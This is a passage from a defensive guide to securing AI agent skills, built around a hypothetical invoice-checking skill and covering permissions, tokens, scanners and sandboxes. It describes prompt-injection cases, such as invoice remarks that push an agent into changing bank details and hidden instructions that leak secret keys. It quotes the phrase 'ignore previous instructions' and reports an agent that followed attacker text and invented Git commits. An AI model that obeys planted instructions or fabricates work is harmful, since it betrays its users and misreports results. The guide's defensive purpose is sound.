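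The dates of the ClawHavoc campaign give a rough test of a waiting period for skills. A large wave of malicious skills appeared between 31 January and 2 February. Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February, so a three-day wait would have protected a company from that wave if it read the warning. But the campaign's first skill appeared on 27 January and would have cleared the same wait before the disclosure. A delay also doesn't stop an author who behaves well for months and then adds malicious code, unless somebody examines the new version during the wait.

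InfoQ describes a sharp argument among programmers over such delays, prompted by GitHub's separate 72-hour freeze on important npm accounts after a change of email address. One critic had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, and could have used it to reset the author's password and send code to about 70,000 companies. The critic argued that a 72-hour freeze would have made no difference, and wanted authors to sign their packages themselves. An opponent replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because few people can publish updates and there is a delay, and that a compromised build system will also sign malware.

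The TanStack attack supports the opponent's argument about keys kept inside the build system. A key the author kept elsewhere would have been harder to steal, and would also have protected the package with the expired domain. Neither kind of signature helps against a malicious author, but a delay might. A company that can use signatures and a delay together has little reason to choose between them.

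For skills written inside the company, waiting achieves nothing by itself, because no outside researcher will look at invoice-check. The three-day wait helps only if a reviewer reads the changes or a few accountants try the new version on copies of real invoices. GitHub gives no measurements to support choosing three days, so a company may reasonably choose a longer wait for a skill that can change the ledger.

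Urgent fixes need a different rule, since every day of waiting leaves a known flaw open. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately, and a company can do the same for skills if it waives only the wait. The new version must still go through review and get its own approved hash. Attackers can label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so someone other than the publisher should confirm that the flaw exists. If the review can't happen the same day, the company can switch off the affected part or return to an earlier version without the flaw. With invoice-check, the accountants could still get their reports and post corrections by hand until the review was finished.

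## What should a script be allowed to reach?

If the hash matches, the accountant's laptop runs the version of invoice-check that the company approved. But on an ordinary desktop operating system, the script still runs with the accountant's ambient authority, so it can reach the email account and every password saved in the browser, even though it needs neither to compare invoices with a ledger.

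Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in 1975, and Android applies a version of it when an app has to request access to the camera. Skills usually make no such request. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that installing a skill lets its author direct how the agent uses the rights it already has, without granting any new ones.

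This makes the agent a possible "confused deputy", a trusted program that somebody tricks into misusing its own access. A supplier who can't log in to the company's ledger could write a remark on an invoice that causes the agent to change the supplier's bank details. The ledger would accept the change because the agent has the right to make it. Employees could exploit the agent in the same way. If the finance agent runs under a shared account that can open every finance folder, including payroll, a junior accountant with no access to payroll could find out what a colleague earns by asking the agent.

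### Four limits at once

A good rule for both cases is that a script's effective access should be the intersection of four sets of permissions:

effective access = user ∩ agent's role ∩ skill ∩ task

An action goes ahead only if the user may do it, the agent's role permits it, the company approved the skill for it, and the current task needs it. The junior accountant's question about salaries is refused because the accountant may not see that information, even though the shared account could open the file.

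For a report on October's invoices, the limits might look like this:

| | The accountant may | The finance agent's role permits | invoice-check's approval covers | This report needs | Effective access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Open finance and payroll folders | Read finance folders; write reports | Read the invoice folder; write reports | October's invoices; one new report | Read October's invoices; write one report |
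| Network | Visit any website | Reach the ledger server and the bank's website | Reach the ledger server | The ledger server | The ledger server |
| Commands | Run any installed program | Run Python and a few file tools | Run one script, with or without the posting option | The script without the posting option | The script without the posting option |
| Credentials | Read and change the ledger | Read and change the ledger | Read the ledger; change it only when posting | Read the ledger | A short-lived, read-only ledger login |

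If the accountant then wants to post corrections, that is a new task with its own limits, including a login that can change the ledger. The limits should also name this company's ledger rather than just "the ledger", or the agent could open the sister company's books by mistake.

The company can write down the first three sets in advance, but the fourth depends on what the accountant has just typed. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, but they leave the question open.

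This question has a fairly good answer for a bundled script, because the script has few options and the harness can match each one to a set of permissions. A script that the agent writes on the spot hasn't been individually approved, so the company needs default permissions for it, perhaps read-only copies of the data and no network access. In either case, the harness should fix the task's limits before the agent opens the first invoice, because a hostile remark in an invoice could lead the model to widen any limits it can change.

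### The allowed-tools field

The format's allowed-tools field approves tools in advance but doesn't limit a skill to them. According to Pandey and colleagues, at least one major agent skips the confirmation prompt for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. A reviewer who sees "allowed-tools: Read" in invoice-check's SKILL.md could easily conclude that the skill can only read files, but the agent could still open a command line for it, after whatever confirmation it normally requires. If the skill's author added the command line to the list, the agent would skip that confirmation too.

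The skill's author writes the list, and nothing checks it against the skill's files. The list has no term for reading credentials or environment variables, the settings where programs often keep access keys, so an author can mention such needs only in a free-text note on compatibility.

Listing too many tools is a worse mistake than listing too few, because the agent stops asking before it uses tools the skill doesn't need. A list that is too short misleads a reviewer about what the skill does, but the agent still asks before using the missing tools. A reviewer should therefore question each entry, and can usually delete the whole field, which only adds a few more prompts. The actual limits have to be set in the harness, the operating system or the service that holds the data.

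### How much public skills can reach

Pandey and colleagues measured what skills, malicious or not, could do with an agent's access. Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, they scanned 6,309 listings from two marketplaces (3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub). A language model read every file in each skill and listed the capabilities it found evidence for. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in an isolated environment. Unlike some earlier researchers, the team did not select for suspicious skills, so the results include harmless ones too.

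The model found evidence of running shell commands in half the listings, reading files in 35%, writing files in 31%, sending data over the network in 31% and using credentials in 13%. Shell commands matter most because a skill that can run them can usually do the rest as well.

Of the 6,061 skill listings whose metadata the researchers could parse, only 770 declared any tools in advance. Of those declarations, 59% understated what the skill could do, 39% overstated it, and only 22% matched it. Some understated one capability and overstated another. Authors on ClawHub declared tools nearly twice as often as authors on skillsmp, but 88% of their declarations understated the skill's capabilities, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

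These percentages don't describe the marketplaces as a whole, because the researchers left out the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and the ones nobody uses. One publisher accounts for 266 listings. A model inferred the capabilities, and the scanner belongs to Metano Labs, which employs three of the paper's five authors. Nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner.

The test runs support the shell figure only weakly. The researchers recorded shell use in 518 listings, about one in twelve, and explain that a single run exercises only a small part of a skill's code. But for a smaller group, they also ran the agent without the skill, and it still used the shell every time. The shell use in the 518 listings may therefore come more from the agent than from the skills. The finding that half of the skills *could* use a shell is based on reading their files.

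Even if that share is somewhat too high, a search for malicious skills would miss most of the exposure. Among the listings that the scanner rated as high or critical exposure, four in five had no sign of malicious intent. Pandey and colleagues suggest that reviewers look for risky combinations instead. They found 397 listings that could both use credentials and send data out, few enough for people to read by hand. They also found 628, some of them among the 397, that combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, known as the "lethal trifecta". invoice-check can't avoid the first two, because it reads bank details and text written by suppliers. That is a strong reason to deny it internet access.

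### A login for the agent

If the agent uses the accountant's own login, the ledger server can't tell the two apart, so it can't give the agent narrower permissions or record which of them made a change. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes people handing their credentials to agents as a common but bad practice. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it.

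The type of credential matters too. An API key, a long password that one program uses to call another, often gives broad access and works for anyone who has it. People leave such keys in configuration files, logs and Markdown documents, and SKILL.md is a Markdown document. A token can be much narrower. For the October report, the company's login service could issue one with these contents:

```text
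User:     the accountant
Agent:    finance-agent-07
Valid at: the ledger server
Rights:   read entries for October 2026
Expires:  15 minutes after issue
```

This is a delegation token because it names both the person who asked for the work and the agent doing it. The ledger server can check the rights of both and record both names. A thief who copied the token would have at most 15 minutes to read one month's entries. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires whoever presents the token to prove that they hold a matching private key, so a stolen token would be useless without the key.

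Reading and writing should have separate roles. The report gets a read-only token, and the posting option needs a different one. Suppose an accountant edits the script so that it always posts corrections, and nobody checks its hash. With a read-only token, the ledger server would still reject the posts, because editing the script on the laptop doesn't change the server's rules. The posting role can be narrow as well. If it can change invoice amounts but not bank details, the supplier's false notice can't get the bank details changed, even if the agent accepts it as real.

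These limits work only if the script has no other means of access. If the accountant's own ledger password is stored on the same laptop, the script could use that instead. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may find forgotten credentials while looking for a way to finish its task. The company therefore has to remove stray keys and passwords, or run the agent in a sandbox that can't reach them.

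Enterprise Security Tech reports on government guidance that also calls for separate identities and narrow permissions. It warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments while its actions looked legitimate in the audit log. A separate login limits which payments the agent could approve and lets the company cut off the agent without locking out the accountant, though it doesn't remove the danger.

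### What followed the NIST paper

The February concept paper proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) to show how existing identity standards could work for agents inside companies. It excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. The standards Booth and colleagues listed as candidates included OAuth, which issues tokens like the one above; SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other systems can verify; and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across systems. SCIM would help with retiring agents, which few companies do formally.

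The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the August post drew on them. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. By mid-November the centre had published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. But on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE still invited comments and listed a draft project description as future work. (The page now uses "SI", for superintelligence, where the paper had "AI".) The project's planned practical guide is therefore unlikely to appear soon.

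Companies don't need to wait for it to use short-lived, narrow tokens, which NIST says are available today. The harder problems begin when one agent passes work to another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper, likewise considers today's frameworks adequate for simple cases and treats delegated authority as a long-term question. invoice-check is a simple case, with one accountant, one agent and one ledger. If the finance agent handed the currency conversion to a second agent, the second should get less access than the first. Transaction Tokens, a specification still under development, is meant to narrow permissions in this way at each step.

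Companies that answered a separate NIST request about agent security broadly agree on limiting what agents can reach. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those that want agents to have unique credentials, narrow permissions and access that can be withdrawn at machine speed. Okta's support is unsurprising because it sells identity software. The respondents also agree that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a sound foundation but don't cover everything agents require.

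Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. A token that names the accountant is useful at the company's own ledger, but the company may not want to send that name to every outside service the agent visits.

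### Permissions for each skill

A login limits the agent as a whole, but the agent may use dozens of skills. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that adds a limit for each skill. Every skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists capabilities, such as reading files or sending data to a website, and states whether each is allowed, denied or requires a person's confirmation. An entry can also restrict a capability further, for example to one folder. Unlike the allowed-tools field, the manifest can specify access to secrets and environment variables.

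SkillGuard checks every tool call against the manifest before the agent carries it out. Shell commands need an extra step, because a command like "run this script" shows little about what the script will do. A second, read-only agent examines the command and any script it calls, and works out which capabilities they need. In one test, an attacker added a plausible backup step to a skill for editing Word documents, with a script that sent the document to the attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the manifest didn't include sending data to the web.

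The researchers tested 50 skills with three agents. Each skill had a safe version and two with malicious instructions, one where the instruction blended in and one where it was obvious. Another language model judged whether each attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the legitimate task. The percentages below are without and then with SkillGuard:

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
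|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0 → 54.0 | 56.0 → 36.0 | 92.9 → 92.9 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24.0 → 6.0 | 48.0 → 14.0 | 97.6 → 78.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0 → 2.0 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 70.7 → 70.7 |
| All three | 35.3 → 20.7 | 36.7 → 18.0 | 87.1 → 80.6 |

SkillGuard stopped somewhat less than half of the blended attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and about half of the obvious ones. For Claude Code, the difference is a single attack in each column, which is too small to support a conclusion. The models are also small and well behind today's best. The test approved every request that a manifest had declared, as a user who clicks "allow" by reflex would, so an attentive user might have stopped more attacks.

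Many of the remaining attacks used permissions that the skill needed. One was an instruction for an email skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The manifest allowed the skill to send email, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking it. Pan and colleagues suggest listing the permitted destinations as well, which would help in this case. It wouldn't help against another attack, which replaced politically sensitive words in a document the skill was supposed to edit, because access rules can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one in the same file.

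The manifests in the test were also better than a company should expect. Two researchers studied the safe version of each skill, wrote its manifest independently, and then settled their differences. The declarations that Pandey and colleagues examined suggest that many manifests will be wrong if a company leaves them to the skills' authors. The reviewer should instead work out the entries from the skill's files, as with the permissions in the registry.

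### Do tight permissions break useful work?

An agent that can't open a file it needs will fail at its task. In SkillGuard's evaluation, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 87.1% to 80.6% across 124 runs. All of the loss came from Codex CLI, which completed 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests lacked permissions the tasks required.

That is a noticeable drawback, though the estimate is rough. The skills in these runs also contained the blended attacks, so the figures don't show how often SkillGuard would disrupt ordinary work. With SkillGuard, Codex CLI also took 92% longer on average, partly because it tended to make a new plan after each refusal, and Gemini CLI took 42% longer. Claude Code tended to stop when refused and finished 43% sooner. Token use rose by about a quarter on average.

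Sometimes a refusal saves work. In one run, the agent had to summarise recent changes in a Git repository that didn't exist. Without SkillGuard, it followed the attacker's instructions, created a repository, invented seven commits and summarised them, which took almost 20 minutes. With SkillGuard, it reported after 80 seconds that the task was impossible.

A company can reduce the burden by finding out what a skill needs before it enforces the limits. For one month-end, the harness could record every action that invoice-check's manifest doesn't allow, without blocking it. The technical owner would then add the permissions the skill needed and investigate the other actions. Because nothing is blocked, this trial is safe only for a skill that has passed review, and it should preferably run on copies of the data. Once the limits are in force, the harness should name the missing permission whenever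 it refuses an action, so that the agent can report it to the accountant instead of looking for a way around the limit.

When a task needs unusual access, a temporary permission is better than a permanent one. NIST notes that companies struggled with accumulating permissions long before agents arrived, and an agent can try far more of them in an hour than an employee would. Limits can be looser where mistakes would do little harm. For example, letting the reporting script read September's invoices as well as October's is unlikely to do much harm as long as the script has no internet access. The company can allow that and keep its strictest limits for network access and changes to the ledger.

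## What does scanning a script find, and what does it miss?

Before setting permissions for invoice-check, a reviewer has to find out what the skill does. A careful person can read all of it in half an hour, but a company with several hundred skills usually has a program check them first. The program either examines the files without running them (static scanning) or runs the skill in isolation and records what happens (test execution).

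### Reading the files

The simplest static scanners look for patterns in text. A rule might match a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately, or any code that reads environment variables. NVIDIA's free scanner, *SkillSpector*, covers more than 60 patterns. It adds 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains a script. It recommends "do not install" if the score is above 50.

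A legitimate script can quickly reach a high risk score. If invoice-check starts another program to read PDFs and takes its ledger login from an environment variable, the scanner could raise two high-severity findings, and the score would be (25 + 25) × 1.3 = 65. Pattern rules also ignore context. Cisco's scanner flagged `re.compile()`, a harmless Python function for searching text, as possible code injection because its rule matched any function called "compile".

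Some scanners parse the code first, so they can tell a command that runs from one that only appears in a comment. Data-flow analysis goes further and follows values through the program. Suppose invoice-check converted each PDF to text like this:

```python
name = invoice.filename
command = "pdftotext " + name
os.system(command)
```

The supplier chooses the file name, and the last line passes it to the operating system as part of a command, so a supplier could run a second command on the accountant's laptop by putting it in the file name. The scanner marks `name` as untrusted, carries the mark to `command`, and raises an alarm when the marked value reaches `os.system`. A pattern rule would flag the last line too, but it would also flag a script that ran a fixed command.

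*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gives each value two marks, one for whether it may control an operation and one for whether it may leave the machine. Text from a public web page can be sent anywhere but must not be used as a command. A password must not leave the machine, whoever supplied it. If the scanner can't work out what a function does, it assumes the function's output still depends on its input.

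Other checks cover a skill's libraries and secrets. SkillSpector looks up each library in OSV.dev, a public database of known flaws, or in a small built-in list when it has no internet access. This finds an old library with a published flaw, but not a malicious release that nobody has reported yet. Secret checks search for text that looks like a password or an access key. They miss a common leak, in which a developer prints a login token while testing a script and forgets to remove the line. The token may never appear in the skill's files, but it reaches the model's context with the rest of the script's output. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found, in a study of 17,022 skills, that such debugging output accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerability patterns.

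### Reading the instructions and the code together

Suppose invoice-check also had a small script that uploads any file to any address. The code is harmless by itself, and many legitimate skills contain something similar. The skill is fine if the instructions in SKILL.md are to send the finished report to the company's auditor, but it steals data if they are to send the payroll folder to an unknown address. A scanner that reads only the script can't distinguish the two. In the credentials study, 76.3% of the cases required reading the instructions and code together.

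Some dangerous skills need no script. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to summarise the user's SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and include them in the reply. This leaks the keys through the conversation, with no suspicious code for a scan to find.

A language model can read both parts and compare them. In Gandhi and colleagues' scanner, the model that reviews the instructions has no tools, so a hostile skill can't make it run anything. The model must quote the lines that support each suspicion. A second check tests whether the suspected behaviour exists, whether outside content can trigger it, and whether the result goes beyond what the user allowed. In their tests, this check reduced the share of harmless skills wrongly flagged from 33.5% to 4.6%.

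The review takes only about five seconds for a typical skill, but it has gaps. The scanner skipped 34 of 1,587 skills because their instructions were too long, and a company should not assume such skills are clean. A model's verdicts also vary. When Liu, Wang and colleagues ran their classifier three times on the same skills, 94.5% of the verdicts were identical. When they reworded the prompt, agreement was 91.0%.

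A mismatch between what a skill claims to do and what it does is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. *SkillConsist* (2026) found at least one inconsistency in 259 of the 500 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub. Across its whole test collection, which also included 133 packages from a set of attack examples, most inconsistencies were promised features that didn't exist or statements that contradicted the code. Of the 442 inconsistencies, 41 involved undeclared behaviour. A reviewer with little time should check for undeclared behaviour first, because a missing feature rarely hurts anyone.

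Two skills that are safe alone can also be dangerous together. Gandhi and colleagues found one skill that searches old conversations and another, by a different author, that posts messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. They hid an instruction in a stored conversation telling the agent to send out a secret key. An agent with GPT-5.2-Codex followed it in 2 of 12 runs, and one with GLM-5 in 7 of 12. Neither skill had a scan finding on its own. A company should therefore rescan all its installed skills together when it adds a new one, particularly one that can send data out.

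### Running the skill in a test

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to use test execution. In January 2026, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces and used pattern rules and a language model to select 4,287 for testing. They ran each selected skill three to five times, with different inputs and a 60-second limit, in its own isolated container with fake passwords and keys as bait. Monitoring software recorded the skill's network traffic, file access and requests to the operating system.

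Of the 4,287 skills, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed those 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, and the marketplaces later removed all 157. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences, whose normal work resembles an attack.

This is much stronger evidence than a matching pattern, because there are few innocent reasons for a bait key to arrive at a stranger's server. But a test only shows what the script does during the test. A malicious invoice-check that sent out the ledger on the last day of each month would pass a test run on the tenth.

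To estimate how many malicious skills they had missed, Liu, Chen and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They classified 93.2% of these as having dormant triggers, meaning code or instructions that wait for some condition. Applying that rate to all 4,130 and counting every skill with a dormant trigger as malicious would add about 3,850 to the 157 they had confirmed. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that most of the 605 suspicious but unconfirmed skills were harmless, and plenty of legitimate code waits for a condition. It is safer to treat 157 as a minimum than to rely on the larger estimate.

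The reported precision of 99.6% (the share of flagged skills that really are malicious) also needs careful interpretation, because the test left out the ambiguous cases, which are the hard ones. The malicious half of the test set consisted of skills the same process had already confirmed, and the harmless half consisted of skills without any static warning.

A company can test its own skills more thoroughly than a researcher can test 4,287 skills written by strangers. For invoice-check, the technical owner could supply copies of real invoices and a decoy ledger, run the script with and without the posting option, and set the test machine's clock to the end of the month.

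### How many skills are dangerous?

Published rates of flagged skills range from less than 1% to more than a third. Snyk scanned skills from ClawHub and skills.sh in February 2026. *MalSkills* (2026) applied a different scanner to about 150,000 skills from seven registries, and *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 skills from ClawHub.

| Source | Skills examined | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
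| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one potential security flaw | 36.8% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability pattern | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least one critical problem | 13.4% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one high-severity pattern, as a sign of malicious intent | 5.2% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Malicious content that reviewers confirmed | 1.9% |
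| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Malicious after manual review of 620 flagged skills | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious after a test run and two reviews | 0.16% |

Most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted as a flaw. The 26.1% reported by Liu, Wang and colleagues includes flaws as minor as a library without a fixed version. They estimate that the true share is between 23% and 30%. They checked their scanner against 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. It found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable.

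The 5.2% is based on severity ratings that Liu, Wang and colleagues assigned to each pattern in advance, without examining the intentions of the people who wrote the skills. A skill that collected environment variables, for example, automatically received a high rating. NVIDIA's documentation nevertheless repeats the figure as the share of skills that "show likely malicious intent". The 0.16%, about one thirtieth as high, comes from the same two marketplaces a month later, from a team that included several of the same researchers.

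The confirmed rates, on the other hand, are too low because researchers confirm only what they examine. In the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, 94,093 skills matched no pattern and never ran in a test. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Snyk's technical report, says its reviewers didn't have time to check every flagged skill. Marketplaces also delete malicious skills before researchers can collect them.

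The rate of malicious skills also varies by marketplace and over time. During ClawHavoc, 12% of the skills that Koi audited on ClawHub were malicious. A single publisher can change the rate too. Of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 85 came from one publisher, and each of those posed as a different well-known brand.

Gandhi and colleagues offer a more useful estimate for a company that installs mainly well-known skills. They scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. Their scanner reported 59 findings in 43 skills. Three outside analysts confirmed 53 of the findings, rating one as high severity, 11 as medium and 41 as low. None of the skills was malicious. The findings represented 41 separate weaknesses, and the researchers built a working attack for each. In about half, outside content could control the code or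 commands that the agent ran.

None of these studies sampled companies' private skills, where honest mistakes like the one with the file name are probably the main problem.

### Why scanners disagree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions from ClawHub. VirusTotal checks files with about 70 antivirus programs. A static analyser searches for dangerous patterns in code and text. SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and declared capabilities. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner.

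The overlap between the scanners' warnings was bound to be small, because SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills and each of the other scanners flagged less than 8%. But it is small even allowing for that difference. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal had flagged, compared with 49% of skills overall, so a warning from one is a weak predictor of a warning from the other.

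The scanners look for different things. Antivirus programs recognise known malware in a skill's files, whereas SkillSpector mostly warns about broad powers and poor disclosure. ClawHub's automated review, which uses a language model to assess the scanners' results and other information, classified 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14, while 50 had no flag from any scanner. Of the 25,504 skills the review classified as suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. No person checked the verdicts for this comparison, so it does not show which scanner is right. Koc and colleagues, who describe the system, work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, which supply two parts of it.

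Scanners also use different names for the same problem. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four scanners' reports on 386 skills and grouped the findings by attack mechanism. About 80% of the mechanisms appeared in only one scanner's report. Some of these were additional risks, but others were the same risk under a different label. In a separate comparison on malicious skills, two scanners flagged the same command, which downloaded and ran a program. Cisco's scanner labeled it a supply-chain attack, and the other labeled it data exfiltration.

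Scanners can also reach different verdicts on the same skill. One skill in the study supplied an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk's scanner rated this high severity and blocked the skill. SkillSpector passed it with a medium warning about something else, and two other scanners passed it without mentioning the token.

Taking a vote among scanners is therefore a poor solution. If ClawHub had blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would have stopped at most 14 of the 206 that its review judged malicious. Blocking every skill that any scanner flagged would have removed half the marketplace. Gao and colleagues point out that agreement among scanners is also weak evidence that a skill is safe, because they may all miss the same problems. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks.

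Tests on skills already known to be malicious or harmless give a better idea of accuracy. On the full *MalSkillBench* collection, Sentry's scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 23.4% of the harmless ones (937 of 4,000). Gandhi and colleagues tested their own scanner on 1,000 skills from the same collection. It caught 91.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

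SkillSieve, one of the rival scanners tested on another collection, raised very few false alarms but found only 55% of the problem skills. It uses simple rules to decide which skills a language model will read, and the rules had discarded most of the skills it missed. A company that uses a first filter to save money should expect the same weakness.

Good test results may not carry over to new attacks. Of the 703 real malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, 607 used a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first, much as in ClawHavoc. A scanner that detected only this trick would catch most of those samples. Several scanners are also free, so attackers can keep revising a skill until it passes.

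### What a warning is worth

In September 2026, Alfred Churchill of Workloft, a small company that runs its own agents, scanned 53 installed skills with SkillSpector, which flagged 15 for deletion. Churchill (2026) reports in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* that almost all of the 15 were official plugins from the agent's maker. One got a prompt injection warning because it quoted "ignore previous instructions" while telling the agent not to obey such text.

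A larger trial followed in November. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, scanned 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They set aside 5,174 high findings that a single rule had raised about bundled libraries, then read all 276 remaining high or critical findings. They found nothing malicious. Seven findings were accurate, and the other 269 (97.5%) were false positives.

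They then wrote ten malicious skills and checked whether a gate that stopped anything with a high or critical finding would block them. It blocked nine, but it would also have stopped 41 of the 107 harmless items. SkillSpector's own score would have let four of the ten malicious skills through.

One company ran this trial, using ten homemade attacks and leaving SkillSpector's optional language-model stage off. SkillSpector's developers recommend that stage for best results, and it might have reduced the number of false alarms. The trial still shows that a scanner can catch most attacks even when nearly all its warnings are false.

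This happens because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills, of which 50 are malicious. The scanner detects 90% of malicious skills and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones. It catches 45 of the 50, but it also flags 995 of the 9,950 harmless skills. The company gets 1,040 warnings, and only 45 of them (4.3%) concern a malicious skill. In general:

share of warnings that are right = (M × d) ÷ (M × d + H × f)

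Here M is the number of malicious skills, H the number of harmless ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The table applies the formula to other cases, again with 10,000 skills:

| Detection and false-alarm rates | Malicious skills | Caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 50 | 45 | 995 | 4.3% |
| 90% and 10% | 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% |
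| 91% and 1.2%, as for Gandhi and colleagues' scanner on *MalSkillBench* | 50 | 46 | 119 | 28% |
| 90% and 38%, as in Alfred and Bob's trial | 50 | 45 | 3,813 | 1.2% |

If 500 skills are malicious instead of 50, about a third of the same scanner's warnings are correct. A warning about a new skill from an open marketplace during an attack therefore deserves more weight than the same warning about a colleague's skill. A buyer should ask about false alarms first, because raising detection from 90% to 100% would add only five correct warnings to the first row of the table, while reducing false alarms from 10% to 1.2% would remove almost 900 wrong ones.

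ClawHub's data show the same effect. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills there, and the marketplace's review judged 150 of them malicious, or about 3%.

NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* advises companies to block the release of any skill with a high or critical finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts it. Churchill advised never letting the scanner block anything automatically. These positions are close if "block" means holding the skill until a person has read the finding. Workloft itself now runs this kind of gate. Automatic, final rejection makes sense only when the evidence is nearly certain, such as when a file's hash matches known malware.

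Liu, Wang and colleagues' reviewers spent 15 to 30 minutes on each skill. At that rate, reviewing the 1,040 flagged skills would take 260 to 520 hours, and reviewing all 10,000 would take about ten times as long, which is the main argument for scanning first. But five malicious skills would remain among the 8,960 that passed, so a clean scan isn't a reason to give a skill wider permissions.

Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms may also stop reading them carefully. Workloft's nightly scan therefore reports only findings that nobody has reviewed. For invoice-check, the technical owner could record once why the script needs to start a PDF reader, and attach the explanation to the approved version's hash. If version 2.4.0 then produced a new warning about sending data to the internet, the reviewer would see only that warning, without twenty familiar ones alongside it.

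## What does a sandbox contain, and what does it leave exposed?

Some dangerous skills will pass any scan, and a script that the agent writes during a task may run before anyone looks at it. A sandbox limits the damage in both cases because its restrictions don't depend on anyone having judged the script correctly. It can also enforce the permissions listed in the registry.

A script can open a file, start another program or use the network only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system). Sandboxes differ mainly in how they restrict these calls and in whether the calls reach the same kernel that runs everything else on the machine.

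### Four kinds of isolation

The lightest kind of sandbox restricts one running program and anything it starts. On a Mac, the harness can use Seatbelt, a system feature that limits a program to a list of files it may read and write. On Linux, seccomp blocks dangerous system calls and Landlock restricts files. The system calls that are still allowed go to the laptop's own kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a malicious script escape.

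A container gives the script its own view of the files, running programs and network. In a container that holds only October's invoices, invoice-check can't open the payroll folder because that folder doesn't exist there. But a container shares the host machine's kernel.

gVisor is a program that sits between a container and the host's kernel and handles most system calls itself. An attacker would have to break gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel.

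A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel doesn't automatically control the host, but could still reach it through a flaw in the software that runs the VM. Firecracker creates small VMs by leaving out most of the simulated devices.

The costs in this table come from Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*:

| Isolation | Boundary | Cost | Fitting use |
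|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on one program | Rules in the host's kernel | Very little slowdown | Everyday work on a laptop, by someone who understands commands |
| Container | Separate view of the system, shared kernel | Little slowdown, more setup | Reviewed scripts on a company server |
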